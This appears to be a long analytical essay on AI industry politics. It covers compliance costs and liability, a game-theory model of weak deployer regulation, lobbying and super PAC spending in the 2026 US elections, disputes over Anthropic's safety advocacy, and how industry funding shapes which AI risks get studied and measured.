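A fixed cost, such as an annual audit of the same length for every company, would barely affect a large firm but would probably put a small one out of business. Liability that grows with the number of users would instead fall more heavily on the large firm. If large developers cared only about their competitive position, they would support audits and oppose this kind of liability.

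Liability takes a larger share of revenue from the large firm than from the small one only if the large firm earns less per user, as assumed here ($20 against $200). If both earned the same per user, liability would take an equal share from each. The small firm would still much prefer liability to the fixed cost.

Averages also don't reflect the risk of a single large claim. A $30 million judgment would cost the large firm 0.3% of its yearly revenue and bankrupt the small one. Investors in start-ups can therefore oppose both audits and liability without contradicting themselves. True Ventures proposed a law to limit AI companies' liability, which would also protect the largest developers.

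Lawmakers can soften these effects by exempting firms below a certain revenue, charging fees in proportion to size, or requiring insurance, which replaces unpredictable claims with regular premiums. When a large company supports a safety law but opposes an exemption for small firms, there is much stronger reason to suspect that it wants protection from competitors.

### Duties about the future and liability for the present

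Critics of the industry often argue that developers would rather discuss future catastrophes than present harms because rules about catastrophes would cost them less. A law on catastrophic risk might require a developer to publish a safety plan, test whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and report serious incidents. The leading developers already do much of this. A company that wanted only to protect its profits would therefore prefer such a law to liability for its current products, which would apply to harms that have already happened to people who can already sue, such as an author whose books the company copied or a family whose child its chatbot harmed.

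This argument works for rules that require paperwork, but not for rules that can delay a release. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $6 billion a year, a one-month delay postpones $500 million of sales, fifty times the fixed compliance cost in the example above. The loss might be smaller because some customers would keep paying for the old model in the meantime, but others would move to a competitor and stay there.

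In June 2026, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported that the company had disabled them worldwide and called the order disproportionate. A developer cannot easily check the nationality of every user, so an order that covers only foreigners can stop sales to everyone.

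*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. They had lasted about two and a half weeks. Axios reported that the government had also delayed the release of an OpenAI model. A licensing law would give officials permanent power to make such decisions, which they made here without one. A company loses revenue immediately when its model is restricted or delayed, even though the danger that worries the government may lie in the future.

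Rules about present harms can also cost a developer little. If a law requires employers to test hiring software for bias, the employer pays for the test, and the company that built the underlying model may pay nothing. A frontier developer's interests therefore depend less on whether a harm is present or future than on who must pay and whether officials can stop a sale. A self-interested developer would support requirements for disclosure and for tests it already runs, prefer that its customers be legally responsible for how its models are used, and resist any official power to block its models. That would fit the behaviour of the executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not sign the pause letter.

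### When a weak rule on deployers reduces safety

Rules that apply only to deployers have another problem, which *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* demonstrates with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and chooses how safe to make it. A deployer then adapts the system, makes it safer if it chooses, and sells the product. The two companies split the revenue in proportions they agreed at the start. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

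The simplest version can be worked through with small numbers. Let *a* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *b* the final level after the deployer's work. Revenue equals *b*. If the companies split it equally, their profits are:

- developer: ½*b* − *a*²
- deployer: ½*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer and the deployer each contribute 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

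Now suppose a regulator forbids deployers to sell any product with a safety level below 0.49 but places no duty on the developer. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, even though products already exceeded the minimum. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 regardless, so it can stop spending on safety. The deployer then does all the safety work at a cost of 0.2401 and receives 0.245, which leaves a profit of about 0.005, barely enough to stay in the business. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing on safety.

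A lower minimum can do more damage. If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads to a less safe product than no rule. A minimum of 0.38, for example, would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum above 0.5 cannot backfire, because the final product must be safer than the unregulated one. The paper proves that as long as each company gets a share of the revenue, some weak rule will backfire however they divide it. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue.

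Regulating both companies has a different result. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company contributes 0.5 and earns a profit of 0.25. Safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies could not have reached this outcome by promising it to each other without a law to enforce the promise. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so the deployer, which moves second, would gain by doing less than it had agreed.

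A company might therefore ask for regulation because it expects to earn more, and the public might still benefit. That would not count as regulatory capture under the three-part test, since nobody outside the industry is worse off. A developer might also prefer rules that cover only its customers, because in the model the weak rule raises the developer's profit by nearly a third and almost eliminates theirs.

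These conclusions depend on the assumption that customers pay for safety. A bank may pay for protection against fraud, but a rejected job applicant is not the customer of the hiring program that rejected her, so making the program fairer may earn nobody any money. In that case, neither company would spend on fairness without a law, and a weak rule could not reduce that spending. The model also combines every danger, from bias to deception, into one number that a regulator can measure exactly. Its evidence comes from proofs and simulations rather than observations of real companies. The model is a reason to avoid relying on weak rules for deployers, but not a reason to leave deployers unregulated.

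### What companies and civil society told the White House

The government published 10,068 submissions on the AI Action Plan in April 2025. Carvão and colleagues read 45 closely and used a Google language model to sort the full set by type of author and outlook. After they set aside 485 as off-topic, unserious or too vague, there were 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

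Companies focused on American leadership in AI, investment in energy and computing, and freedom from conflicting state laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors wanted federal law to override state rules. Most companies that accepted some form of governance preferred voluntary standards. IBM, for example, favoured voluntary impact assessments over compulsory external audits.

Civil society groups were more likely to ask for duties that a court or regulator could enforce. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights organisations, described wrongful arrests, refused loans and worse health care for marginalised communities, and called for enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wanted public comment before a government agency buys an AI system, partly to "weed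 out bogus products". Hundreds of brief submissions were hostile to AI in general, and many described training on creative work as theft.

Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. They usually treated "safety" as a technical property that tests and standards could ensure, while civil society groups also asked who would be safe and what people could do after a system had harmed them.

The companies wrote mostly about China and economic growth rather than discrimination. Safety advocacy was largely absent from the industry's submissions, with Anthropic the main exception. If companies were using fear of extinction to keep present harms off the agenda, as the distraction claim holds, they made little use of it here. However, they were writing to an administration that had just ordered the removal of barriers to AI leadership, and they may have chosen their arguments to suit it. The submissions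 cannot show what the same companies said privately to other governments or to the previous administration.

The sorting is less reliable than the quotations. The "civil society" category included private individuals, universities, JPMorgan, PepsiCo and the industry's own trade associations, so it cannot be taken to represent the public interest. In a trial, two language models agreed on a submission's outlook about 85% of the time. The model was also instructed to classify comments that stressed American leadership as concerned with national security, so the number with that label is partly a result of the instructions. Carvão, a former IBM executive, also invests in start-ups.

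### Anthropic, which asks for regulation

Anthropic is an exception to the general pattern. In its 2025 submission, it said that "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier developers.

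The self-interested explanation is that a law requiring the safety tests Anthropic already runs would burden its competitors more. Export controls would hold back foreign rivals and the open-weight models that compete with its paid products. A reputation for caution also attracts staff, investors and business customers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum popular in the safety camp, argues that fundraising and competition influence the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

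The other explanation is that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to less careful rivals and may not reduce the danger at all, whereas a law can slow all developers together. The game-theoretic model applies the same reasoning to business partners instead of competitors. A single company may also have both motives, making it both a bootlegger and a Baptist.

Both explanations predict that Anthropic will ask for rules that bind every frontier developer, so the request alone cannot show which is right. Cases in which the company's position on safety harms its own interests are more useful. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is only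 weak evidence against the idea that the safety position is just marketing, because companies list almost every plausible risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. The company's draft federal bill is evidence for that idea, since *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to safety advocates, the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

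The most prominent attack on Anthropic's motives came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". It also said the company had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served itself, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

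*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an announcement in which the centre made its accusations more specific. The centre said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models.

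The signatories came from both camps and from outside them. They included Nate Soares from the safety camp; Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI ethics; Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the safety camp's ideas; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

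So people with very different priorities can cooperate, at least against a particular company. The statement proposed no law, so signing it required much less agreement than supporting a policy would. Some signatories also had a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. The statement singled out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to advance its business. It did not say that Anthropic was more dangerous than its rivals, which it described as taking part in the same race.

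At the listing the next day, Amodei defended the company's record by saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported. This defense does not answer the specific accusations. Months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had presented the usual argument for dropping a promise to pause, which is that a developer pausing alone would only fall behind. The newsletter objected that each loosened commitment speeds up the race and gives every company a reason to loosen the next one.

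The objection and the argument can both be correct, and together they make a strong case for a law. They also show why a company's promise is a poor substitute for one, since commercial pressure is greatest when the promise matters. Anthropic's investors, for example, put more than $81 billion into the company at its listing and will expect a return.

Terry described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for fewer state laws and did not join Anthropic's call for compulsory tests. If strict rules for frontier developers mainly protected established firms, both companies should have wanted them as much as Anthropic did. Either they expect such rules to hurt them more than Anthropic, or they disagree with Anthropic about the danger. The first possibility is compatible with a self-interested Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with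 the claim that the industry as a whole promotes catastrophic risk for profit.

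## Lobbying and election spending by the AI industry

AI companies disagree over regulation, and their political spending reflects this. They pay lobbyists to talk to officials, while their executives and investors fund groups that advertise for or against candidates. Published totals for lobbying and election spending are easy to confuse, and some include money that had little to do with AI.

### AI lobbying and total lobbying

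American lobbying firms must report what their clients pay them and which subjects they raise with officials, but not how much they earn for each subject. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, clients paid Washington firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The last quarter accounted for $37.2 million, 38% more than in the same quarter of 2024. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

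The estimate may be too high because it can include the whole fee when a firm lobbied for the same client on both AI and tax. The search terms were also broad enough to cover self-driving cars and smart glasses. But the estimate leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists and advice that clients don't have to disclose. For example, TurbineOne, which makes AI for defence, gets messaging help from a firm that is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private.

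Some of the money came from the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million, comparable to what Nvidia paid. A society of composers and music publishers paid more than Anthropic did. The $130 million is therefore a poor measure of what AI companies spend to influence policy.

A company's lobbying total covers every subject it lobbies on and usually includes payments to outside firms, so adding it to the $130 million would count some money twice. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent a combined $50.9 million in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The quarterly totals below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*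 (2026).

| Total federal lobbying | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | about the same as a year earlier | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic had spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, still the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the other three companies' combined third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO apparently counts some spending that the table leaves out, so the difference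 between $4.4 million and $7.5 million does not represent one quarter's growth.

Most subjects in the filings are ordinary business concerns. In the first quarter, Nvidia lobbied on export controls, OpenAI on copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing, and Meta on privacy, encryption and the movement of data across borders. Anthropic's filing covered military procurement and "acceptable use policy" because the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the armed forces could do with its models. By the third quarter, AI developers were also lobbying on antitrust.

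Neither discrimination nor human extinction stands out in these accounts, although Anthropic lobbied on national security and, in the second quarter, on AI safety standards. This is only weak evidence against the distraction claim, because a heading such as "AI legislation" does not show what the lobbyist said in the meeting.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the election money passed through two networks of super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so it mainly buys advertising. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret.

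The Leading the Future network began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. By April 2026, Leading the Future said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

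The network's advertisements do not have to mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won the nomination. Such advertising is meant to elect a friendly candidate, whatever the district's voters think about AI.

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action, a non-profit, in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, one of which backs Democrats and another Republicans. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group in February, it said they both wanted more openness from developers about risks, tighter export controls on chips, rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no federal override of state laws unless Congress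 passed stronger safeguards. Most of these are priorities of the safety camp.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, also accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws.

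Many news outlets assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action would pay for election advertising. In April, a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, and Anthropic disclosed that it had forbidden the group to use the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First by making it look like a match for its richer opponent. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and then said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence federal, state or local elections (Anthropic, 2026).

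The condition has less effect than it seems. Public First Action can still praise a politician in an advertisement about AI policy, as long as it does not tell people how to vote. One advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". Tax rules also forbid such a non-profit from making election campaigning its main activity, which lawyers typically take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on campaigning. On that reading, every $20 million it spends on public education allows it to spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections.

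Public First Action said by the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not publish a donor list. In the second quarter it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic arm, according to federal filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to another of the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. One can therefore say that people at Anthropic financed election advertising, but not that the company's $40 million paid for it.

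According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors have donated more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups. The report names Anthropic among the donors, so the total does not measure the money available for electing candidates.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary almost always goes to Congress. Alex Bores, a state legislator who once worked for the software company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-authored the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models.

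Leading the Future attacked Bores with advertisements that warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. It later supported the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act, and CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, Newsday reported. Public First's super PACs then spent heavily on his behalf, as did You Can Push Back, a separate super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

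Bores's opponents used this support against him. In a debate covered by Fortune (2026), his rival Micah Lasher complained that Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were paying to elect Bores. Another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, said technology companies would welcome the regulation Bores proposed because it would give them too much control.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and favoured a moratorium on new data centres, so the seat still went to a supporter of regulation. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher.

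Reported totals for the race range from $15 million to $27 million, partly because they cover different groups. The total in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) includes only the two networks, while Rogelberg's also includes other super PACs that favoured regulation.

| Reported total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $15 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, from filings available just before the vote | Michigan Public |
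| $21.3 million | Both networks' spending for or against Bores | Sledge |
| About $23 million | More than $8.1 million by Leading the Future and about $15 million by Public First | Stan |
| $27 million | $8 million by Leading the Future and $19 million by all the super PACs backing Bores over AI safety | Rogelberg |

Larsen's super PAC probably explains much of the gap between the last two totals. Michigan Public reported that the PAC spent nearly $2 million, while Lasher had mentioned $3.5 million. The difference of almost $2 million between Sledge's and Stan's totals is harder to explain, since both counted the same two networks. Including Bloomberg's contribution, outside groups spent about $37 million, and the groups that supported Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him.

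It is unclear whether Leading the Future's attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which advocates AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Bores also benefited from $19 million of friendly advertising, and any candidate becomes better known during a campaign, so his rise in the polls does not show how much the backlash helped him.

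### The results in November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections, according to a count by the technology critic Molly White, cited by Stan. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of that on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

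The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's super PACs supported Darline Graham, a Republican who lost after her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts their spending on the race at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. White also gives the results of other competitive races.

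| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 by the same group for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 by Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 by Public First against Gabe Evans; $977,000 by Larsen's group for Manny Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
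| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 by Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 by Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

Most Republicans backed by either network lost, so Public First gave its own side too much credit when it called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, where White lists no AI money, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000. A national swing towards the Democrats explains these defeats better than anything the AI groups did.

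Leading the Future told Axios in July that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a friendly member in a safe seat is a success, even if the member would have won without help. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Just before the vote, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns had run ads calling for tech companies to be held accountable. One ad attacked Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support. The count suggests that campaign staff expected this message to work, though Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that openly sided with the Democrats, treated it as decisive evidence that the message did work. Most of the ads linked tech companies to the cost of living or corruption, so even a successful one would reveal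 little about voters' views on AI safety. Rogelberg cites a survey in which voters ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues.

### What spending can and cannot prove

Spending totals do not measure influence, partly because companies spend more when a law threatens them. The third-quarter increase that POGO reported came while at least 99 AI bills were pending in Congress. Heavy lobbying may therefore accompany strict laws even if it weakens them. A company may also spend heavily and only offset a rival's spending.

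Success rates are also a poor measure. By early July, 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future had completed their primaries, and 25 had won. A group can achieve such a record by backing favourites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, could advertise a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

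Election spending may influence other lawmakers even when the spender's candidate loses. A lawmaker who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to introduce a bill. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. It is less effective if voters turn against the spender, and some lawmakers ignored it. Doug Fiefia won a race for Utah's state Senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Examples like Fiefia are much easier to find than examples of deterrence, because legislators who keep quiet for fear of an attack rarely say so.

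The Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations that dominate a policy debate with money tend to get the policies they paid for. Its comparison with crypto offers some support, since Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, after Fairshake's spending in 2024. But the order of events does not show how much the money contributed, because some of the members who voted for the law would have won their seats and supported it without Fairshake.

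Comparison with places where the industry did not spend money would give better evidence. Suppose legislators' support for a strict AI bill fell from 60% to 45% after a super PAC advertised in their states, and from 60% to 50% over the same period in similar states without the advertising. The advertising could then account for only 5 of the 15 points. The comparison would still mislead if the super PAC had chosen states where support was already about to fall, so a researcher would need to know how it chose them.

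Researchers could test for deterrence by asking legislators in confidence why they dropped bills and checking their answers against emails and earlier drafts. After the new Congress meets in January 2027, they could also compare the AI votes of members a network supported with those of unsupported members who have similar records. If the votes differ, the money may have influenced the supported members. If those members already held those views, the money may only have helped elect them, and that would matter only in races they might otherwise have lost.

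### What advocacy groups can afford

Groups that want stronger rules differ greatly in what they can spend. The safety camp has wealthy supporters in the industry it wants to regulate. By late June, super PACs that favoured AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by their opponents. Most of the $28 million went to the race for one Manhattan seat. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about elections when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

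The present-harms camp has nothing comparable in these figures. The nearest equivalent is Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with support from technology workers. It campaigns for both workers' rights and AI safety rules, so it belongs partly to both camps. At the end of June it had nearly $400,000 in the bank, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Most advocacy groups also cannot afford to lobby. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, though that total covers every subject they lobbied on, not just AI.

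Campaign advertisements also told voters about some present harms. Tech Oversight cites estimates that campaigns spent a combined $60 million on advertisements about AI and tech companies' accountability, some of which dealt with children's safety or the use of AI to deny health coverage. But candidates chose those subjects to win votes and can drop them after an election, while Public First Action can keep paying for its own priorities when Congress starts to write a law.

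## How industry money affects which risks are studied and measured

Industry money can influence regulation well before lobbyists and campaign donors try to change what officials decide, because officials seldom act on a risk that nobody has studied, measured or reported. A company chooses which scientists to fund, what outsiders may see of its models and which tests it publishes. Those choices help determine which risks have evidence behind them when a law comes up for debate.

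### Research funding

A company can influence science without asking anyone to change a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes one way this happens, called industrial selection. Scientists already disagree about which questions and methods are best, so a company can fund scientists whose preferences suit it and leave them to work freely. They publish more, win promotion and train students, and their questions spread through the field. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on how inactivity causes obesity. That research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar's role.

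The most detailed measurements concern social media, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recently enough for the journal's disclosure rules to apply. Readers could find a tie in only 20%. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms spread it and shape behaviour. Companies could be causing this pattern by favouring research about users over research about their products. It could also arise because scientists who already study users are more likely to approach a company, since only the company can run experiments across its whole platform.

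AI researchers have similar ties. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for financial links, including past employment, between large technology companies and computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It identified 125 professors with a link and 23 without one, and could not classify another 119. The share with a link is therefore between 47% and 91%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers, reports that papers funded by large technology companies make up a shrinking share of those at leading AI conferences but increasingly influence what other researchers cite.

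Companies also do much of the research themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, searching titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks. The percentages below are shares of each group's generative AI papers, with papers by mixed teams split between the groups according to how many authors each had.

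| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and related behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright and attribution | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Compared with universities, companies gave twice the share of their attention to errors, which annoy customers, and less than half the share to misinformation and medicine. But universities neglected persuasion and copyright as much as companies did, so commercial motives cannot explain the whole pattern. The search would miss a paper that used different words, such as "emotional reliance" instead of "addictive".

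Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, which they say direct attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. Their counts cannot separate these causes. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, also founded a company that publishes technical books, so he has a stake in copyright, one of the subjects they call neglected.

### Access to models and the choice of tests

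Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only its developer has records of what millions of users asked it and what went wrong. Without those records, an outside researcher can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice but not how often patients receive it. Developers have reasons to keep the records private, including their users' privacy and the risk that plaintiffs' lawyers will obtain them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that companies often update their internal safety tests using user logs and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but rarely document or share these practices.

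The tests that developers do publish cover some harms much better than others. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They scored each report from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) on seven subjects, including bias, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They also scored 248 other sources, mostly by outside researchers, on the same scale.

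The developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and the outside evaluations scored 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the team found the outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out.

The change over time is better evidence. Developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. They had reported these costs before, so difficulty cannot be the main reason they stopped. Reuel and colleagues also report a decline for bias, but this is less certain. The bias score dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09, its highest level since early 2023, although each quarter includes only a few models.

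The team also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One, at a for-profit company, said of bias that "given the current political climate" it was "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were legally required. Another said that companies avoided environmental reporting because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but they show that politics affects what companies measure, as well as being affected by it.

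Even where many safety tests exist, they may not cover the languages most people speak. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety tests, of which 165 are only in English. A model could pass all 165 and still give harmful answers in Hausa or Bengali.

Industry may soon have a more formal role in deciding what counts as safe. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. A new task force will carry out the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that its head may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Developers know more than anyone about how their models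 fail, so their help would improve the tests. But if they also choose which risks the standards cover, auditors may never check for the harms left out.

### Conferences and the press

Conference sponsorship is a cheap way for companies to meet and recruit researchers. In 2021, the organisers of the main academic conference on fairness in computing suspended Google's sponsorship after the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead its AI ethics team. The conference could manage without Google's money, but a smaller event might not have been able to. There is little direct evidence on whether sponsorship changes which papers conferences accept.

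Journalists influence the agenda by choosing whom to quote. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) summarises earlier studies of news coverage in several countries. Economic subjects dominated the coverage, and in two of the studies only 4% of the British and German articles cited anyone from civil society. This imbalance doesn't require pressure from advertisers or owners, because a reporter writing about a new product will naturally call the company that made it. These studies predate ChatGPT, and coverage may have changed since.

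*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) covers a more recent period but only 74 articles, all Swedish. Academics wrote 31 of them, more than any other group, including many that warned about long-term risk. Politicians and representatives of non-profit groups never raised long-term risk. A handful of academics appear to have brought existential risk into this debate. For example, one mathematician wrote all four articles by mathematicians. In a small country, a few persistent writers can affect the agenda without much money.

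### Evidence in public comments

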